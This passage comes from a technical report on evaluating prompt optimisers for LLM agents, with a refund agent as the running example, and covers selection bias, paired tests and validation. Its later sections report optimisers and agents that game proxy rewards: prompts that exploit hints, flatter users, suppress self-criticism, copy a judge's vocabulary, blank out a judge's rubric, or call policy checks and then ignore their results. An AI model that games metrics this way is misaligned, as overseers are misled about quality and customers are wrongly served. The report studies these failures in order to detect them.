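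4. overstatement = 0.9 × 0.0632 × 1.03 = 0.059, or 5.9 points

The next table repeats the calculation for larger selection sets. The leads and the overstatement are in percentage points and rounded.

| Queries | *h*² | Measured lead over the average candidate | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

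The prompt selected on the smallest set shows the largest lead but improves the least in reality. Testing 16 candidates on that set instead of four raises the overstatement from 5.9 to about 10 points.

The formula describes the best candidate whether or not the optimiser keeps it. The bias is larger if the optimiser keeps only candidates that beat the current prompt and most candidates are harmful. For example, a single rewrite that is truly 6 points worse than the current prompt, measured with noise of 6 points, will beat it by luck about 16% of the time. When it does, it will appear about 3 points better on average, an overstatement of 9 points.

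The overstatement is harder to calculate when every round reuses the same queries. If the current prompt won through luck, later candidates have to beat its lucky score on those queries, which may keep out some harmful rewrites but also some good ones. Hu and Tang found signs of this effect. With 16 queries, rewrites accepted against an already selected prompt overstated their gains by 5.2 points each, compared with 9.7 in their model for a fresh set. The errors still accumulated, and after 11 to 20 rounds the current prompt's score was 13.6 points too high. It isn't clear that drawing new queries in every round would help. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, the final prompt was worse, though they ran it only three times.

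### What Hu and Tang measured

In each round of the experiments, a language model saw its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set. Most runs lasted 20 rounds. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting banking messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). None of them involved tool calls. The experiments measured the true effects on a separate set of 600 items.

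After the first round, most rewrites were harmful, and the average effect of a rewrite ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points depending on the model and task. Many harmful rewrites could therefore be selected because they happened to score well by chance.

Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses of their main study before the first run and repeated each condition eight times. The gaps below are the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

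| Task and model | Gap, 16 queries | Gap, 256 queries | Held-out gain, 16 queries | Held-out gain, 256 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 queries and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the 16-query search, while the prompt got no better.

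Larger selection sets also led to better prompts on TREC, but not on Banking77, where few rewrites helped. The difference on GSM8K was too small to distinguish from chance.

A version of the formula that counts only accepted rewrites predicted the average overstatement in the first round well. With 16 queries, it predicted 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. For individual tasks, its predictions were sometimes wrong by several points, so a developer shouldn't use it to correct a particular score.

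One might expect a stricter rule for accepting rewrites to help. Hu and Tang tested three:

- a significance test, which accepts a rewrite only if chance is an unlikely explanation for its lead
- a rule that picks the best rewrite on half of the queries and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half
- a rule that shrinks each measured gain according to how often rewrites helped in an earlier pilot

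Over whole runs, none of these rules beat keeping whichever prompt scored better. With 16 queries, the split-half rule ended 1.6 points behind on average and the pilot-based rule 2.1 points behind, although both differences could be chance. The significance test did much worse on TREC, where it ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind for the two models. It accepted only three rewrites in 16 runs, compared with 41 for the simple rule, so it blocked most of the useful rewrites along with the harmful ones. The pilot-based rule improved single decisions on fresh queries, but this advantage disappeared when the loop reused its selection set.

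A good starting prompt leaves less room for real gains. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent TREC instruction and used 16 queries, the loop's reported gain averaged 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 queries, the reported gain was 6.0 points and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6. The shop would face a similar problem improving a prompt that already named `check_policy`.

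Hu and Tang also tested GEPA and MIPROv2, starting from a one-sentence prompt. The reported gain below is the returned prompt's improvement on the selection set.

| Optimiser and task | Selection queries | Reported gain | Held-out gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 |
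| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

GEPA's real gains were about as large with 16 selection queries as with 256. Both versions had a budget of 2,250 evaluations, but the smaller set let GEPA collect about 91 prompts instead of nine. The extra search seems to have made up for the less reliable choice. A small selection set can therefore produce a useful prompt even when the prompt's score on that set is badly misleading. MIPROv2 tests a fixed list of instructions, so it had less to gain from using fewer queries per prompt, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain.

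Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's published gains on separate test sets, so these results don't mean that those gains are inflated. The overstatement arises when a developer takes the gain from the optimiser's own log.

It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to the refund agent. Hu and Tang's models gave nearly the same answer whenever they were given the same prompt and item, whereas an agent may call different tools on each run. If the real differences between prompts are the same size as in Hu and Tang's study, this extra noise should increase the overstatement.

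### Evidence from agents

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had five language models try to improve agents that search documents, use a command line or answer research questions. The models could edit the agents' prompts, tools and code, but they received only an average score on the selection set and had no access to the test set. In 115 of the 162 runs with a selection score (71%), the final agent's test score was lower than the best selection score seen during the search.

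Ursekar and colleagues conclude only that the best visible score is optimistic. They don't attribute the drop in score on the test set to overfitting alone, because its tasks differ from those in the selection set and may be harder. All the runs on one benchmark share the same split, so a single hard test set could lower dozens of scores. The highest selection score may also belong to a different version of the agent from the one submitted.

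Scoring the starting agent on both sets would help separate these explanations. If it also scored 8 points lower on the test set, an 8-point drop for the final agent would not be evidence of overfitting. Hu and Tang's measure of overstatement corrects for this by comparing gains instead of final scores.

Rerunning prompts on the same tasks rules out differences in task difficulty. Zeng, Lan and colleagues did this in *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) for eight runs of GEPA and eight of SkillOpt-Lite, an optimiser that revises written instructions for an agent's skills. The agents worked on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. During the search, the optimisers ran each version once per task and recorded gains that grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues ran every version eight times on each task, the gains disappeared, and results ranged from 0.4 points better to 3.2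 points worse than the starting version.

This is stronger evidence of luck than the drop in *HarnessOpt-Bench*. If the optimisers had fitted the agents to those tasks, the agents should still have done better when they repeated the same tasks. Instead, the optimisers had mostly kept versions that happened to have a good run.

Zeng and colleagues also examined whether the optimisers lacked good candidates or failed to recognise them. They generated 100 sets of skill instructions and tested them repeatedly. Choosing the best set for each task gave a success rate 3.3 to 3.4 points higher than luck alone would produce if all the sets were equally good, so some sets were really better. But in a similar pool, selecting on a single run picked the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. GEPA's selection rule, which used two runs, did so 48.6% of the time. These selections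 used only one or two runs, and the experiment covered only 11 Terminal-Bench tasks, so the result doesn't show that selection fails with a few hundred queries.

Running the same optimiser again can also produce a different prompt. Zeng and colleagues found a median lead of 3.4 points in the papers they surveyed. They calculate that detecting a true difference of that size between two optimisers on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 independent searches with each. Running each optimiser once is therefore weak evidence about which one to use.

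### Two prompts that tied on 24 examples

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used a method based on GEPA to improve a panel of three LLM judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim. One search started with a sceptical judge's prompt and another with a domain expert's prompt.

| Prompts | 24 development examples | 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 53.33% |
| Sceptic first | 66.7% | 59.17% |
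| Domain expert first | 66.7% | 50.83% |

Both new versions of the prompt got 16 of the 24 examples right, one more than the original. On the 120 held-out examples, their scores differed by 8.34 points, and one scored lower than the original.

Ji presents this as overfitting, which may be true of the domain-expert version. But the original prompts also scored about 9 points lower on the held-out examples, so the development set was probably easier. With 24 examples, one answer changes the score by more than 4 points, so prompts that really differ by 8 points can easily tie, even if nobody has fitted them to those examples.

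### Comparing two prompts on the same queries

The shop can get a more precise comparison by running the old and new prompts on the same queries. If a query is hard for both, its difficulty cancels out. The method has four steps:

1. Run both prompts on every query, starting from the same database.
2. For each query, subtract the old prompt's score from the new prompt's score.
3. Average these differences to get the gain.
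4. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of queries. This is the standard error, and the 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose the shop does this with its 100 held-out queries and gets the following counts.

| | Old prompt passes | Old prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt passes | 66 | 15 |
| New prompt fails | 4 | 15 |

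The old prompt passes 70 of 100 queries and the new one passes 81, a gain of 11 points. The per-query difference is +1 on 15 queries, −1 on four and 0 on the rest. The variance of these differences is 19/100 − 0.11² = 0.178, so the standard error of the gain is √(0.178/100) = 0.042. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 19 points. The new prompt is probably better, but the shop knows little about the size of the gain.

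If the shop had treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of queries, the interval would have run from about −1 to 23 points, so the shop couldn't have ruled out that the new prompt was worse.

When the prompts disagree on only a few queries, this interval is unreliable and an exact McNemar test is safer. The test uses only the queries where the prompts got different results, and computes the probability that two equally good prompts would split them at least as unevenly by chance. In the shop's example, where the split was 15 to 4, that probability is about 2%.

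Ji's sceptic-first version corrected seven of the original's errors and introduced none. The McNemar test gives *p* = 0.016, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.67 to 10 points. But this version was the best of seven alternatives, and allowing for that choice raises *p* to about 0.11. Scores for the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points between repeated tests. The gain is more believable because it also appeared on another set of 120 examples, where it was 5 points, and because in all seven corrected cases the original panel had declined to decide, which the rewritten prompt specifically discouraged.

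Pairing reduces noise but doesn't remove the winner's curse. If the shop calculated the interval on the same queries it had used to select the new prompt, the interval would surround an inflated gain.

Because agents vary between runs, the shop should also run each prompt several times on every query and average the scores before subtracting them. It shouldn't count four runs of the kettle query as four queries. Repeated runs of one query provide little information about other requests, so counting them separately would make the interval too narrow. In Wang's example, a programming benchmark of 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect a difference of about 11 points between typical models. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

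The shop should then read the traces of the four queries that only the old prompt passed. If the new prompt made the agent refund ineligible orders in those cases, the 11-point gain might not be worth having.

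## When does a prompt learn the metric instead of the task?

More test queries and repeated runs remove luck from a score, but they can't fix a metric that rewards the wrong thing. The score then rises reliably, even on new queries, while the agent's service to customers stays the same or gets worse.

### Proxy score and true quality

Let *P* be a prompt's expected proxy score over all the requests the agent might receive, and *Q* its expected true quality on the same requests. For the refund agent, *Q* could be the share of customers it treats correctly. If both use the same scale, the difference between the gain that an optimiser reports and the gain in quality has two parts:

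reported gain − gain in *Q* = (reported gain − gain in *P*) + (gain in *P* − gain in *Q*)

A prompt's gain on the selection set can differ from its real improvement at the task for two reasons. One is luck, which shows up as a smaller gain on held-out queries. The other is the metric's error, which held-out queries don't reveal because they are scored with the same metric. Suppose a new prompt gains 20 points on the selection set and 14 on a large held-out set, while the share of customers treated correctly falls by 5 points. Luck then explains about 6 points of the 25-point difference, and the metric's error explains 19.

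In the strict sense, reward hacking means that *P* rises while *Q* falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of available behaviours in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is then never worth less to the owner. In this simple case, a score can safely leave things out if together they are worth no more than any single thing it counts.

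Skalse and colleagues also prove that if every behaviour is possible, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two is constant. For a finite set of behaviours, such as the prompts an optimiser tries, some imperfect proxies are unhackable. A developer can't use the proof to determine whether a particular grader is one of them.

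Other definitions draw the line elsewhere. The scores below are invented.

| Prompt | *P* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After the first edit | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| After the second edit | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| After the third edit | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The third edit is reward hacking in the strict sense. It doesn't count under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which compares the result with the starting point, because 0.68 is still above 0.60. The second edit is milder, since the score rises while quality stays flat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) would count it if the gain came from exploiting an omission in the metric, because its definition doesn't require quality to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats the strict version as a useful warning sign but not a complete definition. Under any of these definitions, an optimiser given only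 *P* will return the last prompt, although the first edit gave the best agent at the lowest risk.

### Two ways to raise the refund agent's score

Suppose the refund agent has eight tools: the four it already uses, and four more that track a parcel, change an address, cancel an order and send a voucher. The shop scores the agent's runs by any-order recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made. In the kettle run, the agent made three of the four reference calls, so its recall is 0.75. An optimiser then adds the line "Call every available tool on every request" to the prompt.

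The agent now makes all four reference calls, so recall rises to 1. Only four of its eight calls are in the reference, so precision falls from 1 to 0.5, and any-order F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.67. The agent gives the customer with the kettle a refund and a voucher, and also cancels the order. The instruction would raise recall just as well on held-out queries.

Measuring precision reveals the problem with this prompt. A state check does too, because some of the extra tools change the database. If all four only read data, the state check would pass. The shop should still measure recall as well as precision, because an agent that makes one correct call and stops has a precision of 1.

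In the other example, the shop uses a precedence rule that requires a `check_policy` call before every `issue_refund` call. It tests the agent on 100 refund requests, of which 70 are eligible. Under the old prompt, the agent never calls `check_policy` and guesses eligibility from the delivery date. It pays all 70 eligible customers and 10 of the 30 ineligible ones. The optimiser adds "Call `check_policy` before every refund." The agent then makes the call each time but ignores the result and pays all 100 customers.

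| Test | Old prompt passes | New prompt passes |
|---|---|---|
| A policy check comes before every refund | 20 | 100 |
| A policy check that returned "eligible" comes before every refund | 20 | 70 |
| State check: the agent refunded eligible orders only | 90 | 70 |

With the old prompt, only the 20 runs without a refund pass the precedence rule. Every run passes with the new prompt, but the agent makes 20 more wrong payments.

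The stricter rule reveals the problem in individual traces, since it fails all 30 runs in which the tool returned "not eligible" and the agent paid. But its average score still rises from 20 to 70, because the other 70 refunds now follow a valid check, so an optimiser that maximised this score would still choose the new prompt. Averaging the rule with the state check wouldn't help, as the combined score would rise from 55 to 70. The shop would do better to reject any prompt that lowers the state check score on ineligible orders, whatever happens to the other scores.

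If the agent had already been paying everybody under the old prompt, the state check would stay at 70. In this milder case, the agent would score perfectly on the precedence rule but make the same number of wrong payments as before.

### What Biddulph and Carroll found

Biddulph and Carroll (November 2026) studied what GEPA writes when the metric has a known loophole. They built three environments, each with a proxy reward for the optimiser and a separate true reward that it never saw:

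- **Hinted MMLU** consists of multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a metadata field. The proxy rewards the hinted answer where there is a hint and the correct answer otherwise. The true reward always requires the correct answer.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** presents users who ask whether a delusional idea is true. The proxy rewards agreement if the user's history shows blind trust in AI, and a sensible reply if the user is sceptical. The true reward requires a sensible reply for everyone.
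- **Word Chain** asks for a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, followed by a critique of the answer. The proxy comes from an LLM judge that reads the critique too, so admitting a weak link can cost points. The true reward scores the chain without the commentary and gives separate credit for honest self-criticism.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the prompts for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll also trained that model on the same proxy rewards with reinforcement learning, which changes its weights.

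The highest-scoring published prompts show how far the two rewards can diverge. The hacking rate is the share of responses that used the exploit when it was available.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The Word Chain prompt instructs the model to call every connection valid and never to express doubt about its answer. One of the Hinted MMLU prompts tells the model to follow a grading script found in the question, regardless of the facts.

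Biddulph and Carroll measured how often a reader could catch the exploit by asking an LLM judge, for each response that used it, whether the prompt stated it. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the judge looked for the exploit in their written reasoning instead. Among models that hacked often, prompts stated the exploit more consistently than reasoning did in all three environments, with the greatest difference in Word Chain. There, when the hacking rate was above 60%, the judge found the exploit in the prompt in 93% of cases if the optimiser was instructed to look for exploits and in 32% under ordinary GEPA, but found it in the trained models' reasoning in only 1%.

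The choice of judge affects these figures. In Targeted Sycophancy, the judge found the exploit in 45% of cases for the trained models that hacked most. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that this would rise to about 75% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, which would narrow the gap but not close it. The two judges disagreed on 18% of reasoning texts but only 4% of prompts, probably because prompts contain instructions, while reasoning often describes an action without the motive.

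The design of the comparison also favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning, so the trained models had no need to mention them. The two researchers expect a smaller difference for complicated exploits.

A bigger reservation is that three of the four versions of GEPA told the optimiser to write reward-hacking strategies into the prompt, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them otherwise. It isn't surprising that a model writes down exploits when told to. On Hinted MMLU, the instruction made almost no difference to how often the prompts stated the exploit. But in each of the other environments, only one run of ordinary GEPA, the version without the instruction, produced a hacking rate above 60%. That is mildly reassuring about how often an optimiser will exploit a loophole unprompted, but it leaves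 little evidence on how openly its prompts would state the exploit.

### Removing the exploit from the prompt

One advantage of a prompt over trained weights is that a developer can delete a bad line. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro remove only the parts that caused hacking. In all three environments, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the hacking rate dropped. The result depended on the information the editing model had, as the Word Chain figures show.

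| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited with only a general definition of hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

When given only the general definition, the editing model left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique". It lacked the information that every user message asked for a critique, and without it the line looks like an ordinary formatting rule. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

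A person reviewing the refund agent's prompt would need similar context. The instruction "Keep replies short and don't mention internal checks" might be a reasonable style choice, or it might hide a missing policy check from a judge that reads only the reply.

None of these tasks involved tools. Each response was a single text, so the experiments couldn't produce an agent that makes the right calls but ignores their outputs. The results apply more to the refund agent's wording than to its call sequences.

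### A prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes a case from production. An agent reviewed contract clauses and explained each decision, and an LLM judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave extra weight to certain standard terms. An optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

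This is the flat case, and nobody had told the optimiser to look for a loophole. The evidence is otherwise thin. Wahi doesn't say how many cases this incident involved, most of the test suites had fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run. With so few cases, luck could explain part of the 57-point rise, but the new preamble makes imitation a convincing explanation for most of it.

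The refund agent could do the same with a judge that scores how well-founded its replies are. It might raise its score by opening every reply with "In accordance with our refund policy and following a full eligibility review", without calling `check_policy` any more often. Checking the trace for an "eligible" result would show that the claim was unsupported.

Quality did fall in another of Wahi's cases, where a data-processing bug had marked some faulty contracts as compliant, including one without its mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the grader counted this as a false alarm, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt. The score improved because the agent had stopped reporting missing tax clauses, which was part of its job.

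In a third case, the loophole was in code that people don't usually think of as part of the metric. An optimiser was revising the instructions of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, and replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 for everything. The human ratings were clustered more closely around 3 than the judge's earlier ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric as the best version. Someone found the mistake by reading the prompt.

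### Can a reader catch the exploit?

Biddulph and Carroll argue that readable prompts make reward hacking easier to detect and remove. The placeholder incident supports this, as does the blunt wording of their own prompts. They also found that they could cut prompts in each environment by more than half while keeping at least 95% of the reward. The shortened prompts still stated the exploit, so a reader doesn't need to work through everything an optimiser writes.

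In the framework paper, which came out two months earlier, Wahi warns that readable text doesn't make behaviour transparent, because a short, sensible-looking edit can interact with different inputs in ways its reader doesn't foresee. The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate exploits the optimiser had to teach the agent from those the agent already had. "Call every available tool" is a new behaviour, so the prompt has to contain it, and anybody reading the prompt can see the problem. An agent that already ignores tool outputs needs no instruction to do so. Its prompt might say "Call `check_policy` before every refund", exactly as a careful developer would write it, but the agent makes the call and then ignores the result.

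Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge this limit and ran into it themselves. In an early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the optimised prompts did not need to forbid criticism. They also saw prompts that encouraged hacking indirectly. One described the model as a "logic engine" that interacts with a grading script, which made the model copy the script's answer more often. Another told the model to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", and it began to support delusions with pseudoscience. Most such cases were left over after the main exploit had gone. They think a careful reader would probably notice that these lines look odd. That seems right for both examples, but not for the `check_policy` line.

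Production experience supports Wahi on the narrower question of whether reading an edit predicts its effect. In Wahi's system, a model reviewed each proposed edit before the tests ran. Over roughly 50 rounds, it approved six edits that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These were ordinary regressions, not exploits. The reviewer was a model, so a human expert might have done better.

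People also misjudge edits that they write themselves. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make it less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt code quality, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Broader tests later measured a 3% drop in quality. The case shows that a clear instruction can still have an effect that neither its writers nor their usual tests detect.

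Limiting the size of each edit doesn't solve this, because a few words can change behaviour a lot. Wahi illustrates this with a small calculation. A model chooses among five outputs, and a stand-in for a prompt can shift their probabilities only within fixed limits. The calculation uses the shift that maximises the proxy score. In one version, the grader overvalues two poor outputs that are rare at the start. In the other, it gives 0.90 to a worthless output that the model already produces half the time.

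| What the grader overvalues | Proxy score, before → after | True quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare outputs | 0.30 → 0.79 | 0.31 → 0.60 |
| The most common output | 0.75 → 0.87 | 0.31 → 0.04 |

The limits on the prompt are the same in both rows. With the first grader, the limits keep the model from concentrating on the rare outputs, and quality nearly doubles. With the second grader, quality falls almost to nothing after a modest rise in the score, because the model only has to do more of what it already did. The numbers are invented, so they can't show how often this happens with real agents. The second row is more worrying for the shop, because its agent already gives confident replies without checking the policy, and LLM judges often accept such replies.

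## How can an improvement be validated independently?

An evaluation can be independent of a prompt's development by using new queries, a different grader, or evidence from actual use. Each can reveal failures that the other two miss.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New queries, same grader | A prompt that won by luck, or that fits only the queries used to write it | Errors in the grader, and kinds of request that no test includes |
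| A different grader | Errors peculiar to the first grader | Errors that both graders share, and luck if the queries are the same |
| Actual use | Requests, settings and combinations of changes that nobody tested | Faults that users don't notice or report |

Code that looks for an "eligible" result in the trace can expose a judge that accepts any confident sentence about the refund policy. But no grader will help if the shop has started selling gift cards and no test query mentions one. The shop would discover that gap from real requests. A customer who wrongly receives a refund has no reason to complain, so the shop should review a random sample of live traces as well as the complaints.

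Validation can also be only partly independent. A second judge that reads the same incomplete log may repeat the first judge's mistakes, and new queries by the same author may leave out the same situations as the original queries.

### A research agent tested on new topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, by Lumer and colleagues, tests a prompt on new queries and, on a small scale, with a different grader. The agent writes reports with citations. One model plans the work and delegates searches of a fixed collection of news articles to a second model. GEPA revised both models' system prompts.

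The grader scores a report 0 if its answer is wrong. If the answer is correct, the score depends on whether each cited link exists in the collection, whether the source is about the claim, whether it supports the claim, and whether the reference numbers match the source list.

Lumer and colleagues put all questions from the same source article into one split, so no topic appeared in more than one. The training and selection sets had 24 tasks each. The held-out set had 500 tasks on 254 topics.

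During the search, the selection score rose from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. The held-out score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The new prompt was better, but reporting the selection gain would have overstated the improvement by a factor of more than two and a half.

Lumer and colleagues ran the search three times with different random seeds. The overstatement below comes from unrounded scores.

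| Search | Selection gain | Held-out gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| B | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

On average, half of the selection gain carried over to new topics. The selection gains also didn't reliably predict which prompt was better. Search A beat search C on the selection set but did worse on the held-out tasks, although the intervals for those two gains overlap.

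The average also doesn't show how many tasks got worse. The prompt from search A raised the score on 287 tasks and lowered it on 147. Its instruction to put the answer first sometimes makes the agent commit to a wrong answer where it would previously have hedged. In a closer check of 200 tasks, the agent newly got 12 answers right and 6 wrong, and each newly wrong answer could lower a score from almost 0.9 to 0. The agent also used about 32% more tokens per query, which the grader didn't count, though this figure comes from only six queries.

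### Copied answers in the winning prompt

GEPA had copied training questions, with their answers and source links, into the winning prompt. This material made up 52% of the planning model's prompt and 39% of the searching model's. It probably explains little of the inflated selection score, because the selection tasks were on different topics from the training tasks, although the share of copied material rose with that score across the candidates. Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflation to luck in choosing among prompts on a small set with a noisy judge.

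They also tested whether the copied answers helped on the questions those answers came from. On the 24 training questions, the new prompt gained 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. They then wrote 96 new questions about the training topics. The gain was 0.071 on topics with copied answers in the prompt and 0.154 on the others.

The copied answers therefore seem to have had no benefit. The test could have shown only a small one, though, because the original prompt already produced correct answers to 22 of the 24 training questions. Several of the copied answers also differed from the dataset's answers.

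Lumer and colleagues expect copying to be a greater danger in narrow fields where the same facts recur, and the shop's field is one of these. An optimiser might find in the traces that `check_policy` allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days and add this to the prompt. The agent would then give the right answer on training, selection and held-out queries until the shop shortened the period to 14 days. To catch this before release, the shop could change the rule in its test database and check whether the agent's replies change.

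### What made the gain carry over

In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues varied the grader that GEPA used during the search. They ran each version twice, then scored the resulting prompts with one fixed grader on 120 held-out tasks.

| Grading during the search | Selection gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate feedback for each criterion | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| The same, with only three score levels | 0.150 | 0.079 |
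| The same, with every report scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| A single number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

GEPA found no improvement in one of the two single-number searches, so the negative average probably comes mostly from the other search. Two searches are enough to suggest that separate feedback helps, but not that using a single number does harm. Scoring every report three times tripled the number of judge calls and did not produce a larger gain.

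Lumer and colleagues also compared the winning prompt with a trimmed version, which they call hand-written although they made it by deleting the copied answers from the winning prompt. This left rules such as giving each claim its own citation. On 100 held-out tasks, the original prompt scored 0.684, the trimmed prompt 0.731 and the full winning prompt 0.767.

The trimmed prompt kept 0.047 of the 0.083 gain, but the 95% interval for that 0.047 is −0.011 to 0.106, so the trimmed prompt may be no better than the original. The comparison also does not show that a person could have skipped the search, because the trimmed prompt's rules came from the search. In a fairer test, someone would write a prompt without seeing GEPA's.

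In the study by Lumer and colleagues, the agent, the model that wrote the edits and the judges all came from OpenAI, so the new prompt might have raised the judges' scores without improving the citations. To check this, one of the researchers labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. On whether a source supports a claim, the OpenAI judge and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each matched the human labels about 80% of the time. The researchers then had Claude rescore 12 held-out tasks. The new prompt's gain was 0.129 under Claude, compared with 0.069 under the OpenAI judges.

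The direction is reassuring, but 12 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. In the main test, the per-task difference between the two prompts had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If these differences vary as much here, the 95% interval extends about 0.18 either side of the gain. Narrowing that to 0.04 would take about 250 tasks.

When the OpenAI judge disagreed with the human about support, it was usually too lenient and accepted a source that was only close to the topic. If this leniency raises both prompts' scores equally, the gain doesn't change. The gain is wrong only if the new prompt produces more of the citations that the judge misjudges. A second grader should therefore score the old prompt's traces as well as the new one's.

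### Correcting a reported score after the search

A search may leave several good prompts, and the developer may want to use one set of fresh queries both to choose among them and to report a score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues propose a method for this called SIREN:

1. When the search ends, freeze the shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a pool of queries that the search never used and split it at random into two halves.
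3. Score every prompt on one half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for better prompts.
4. Score every prompt on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.
6. Reweight the queries at random 2,000 times to estimate a confidence interval, allowing for each query's effect on both the weights and the final scores.

A prompt that gets a high weight by luck on one half gains nothing from that luck on the other.

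The weight of prompt *k* is

exp(*s*ₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ)

Here *s*ₖ is the prompt's score on the half that sets the weights, and a smaller τ gives the best prompt more weight. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal when scores are between 0 and 1. Three prompts that scored 0.81, 0.75 and 0.70 would get weights of 35%, 33% and 32%. SIREN would report the expected performance of a prompt picked almost at random from the three, whereas the shop would deploy the best scorer. With τ at 0.02, the best scorer would get about 95% of the weight.

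Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and law, with eleven open models and two search methods. The winner's reported score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value is based on SIREN's soft weights, so part of the gap exists because the winner was better than the weighted mix. When Zhang and colleagues instead compared each method with how its own deployment rule performed on fresh data, the average errors were 0.22 points for reporting the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

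SIREN's main advantage is therefore its confidence interval, which allows for the selection step. The interval is valid under these assumptions:

- The queries in the pool are independent draws from the requests that the agent will receive.
- The shortlist stays fixed and doesn't depend on the pool.
- The weights change smoothly with the scores.
- The pool is large, because the proof is about what happens as it grows.

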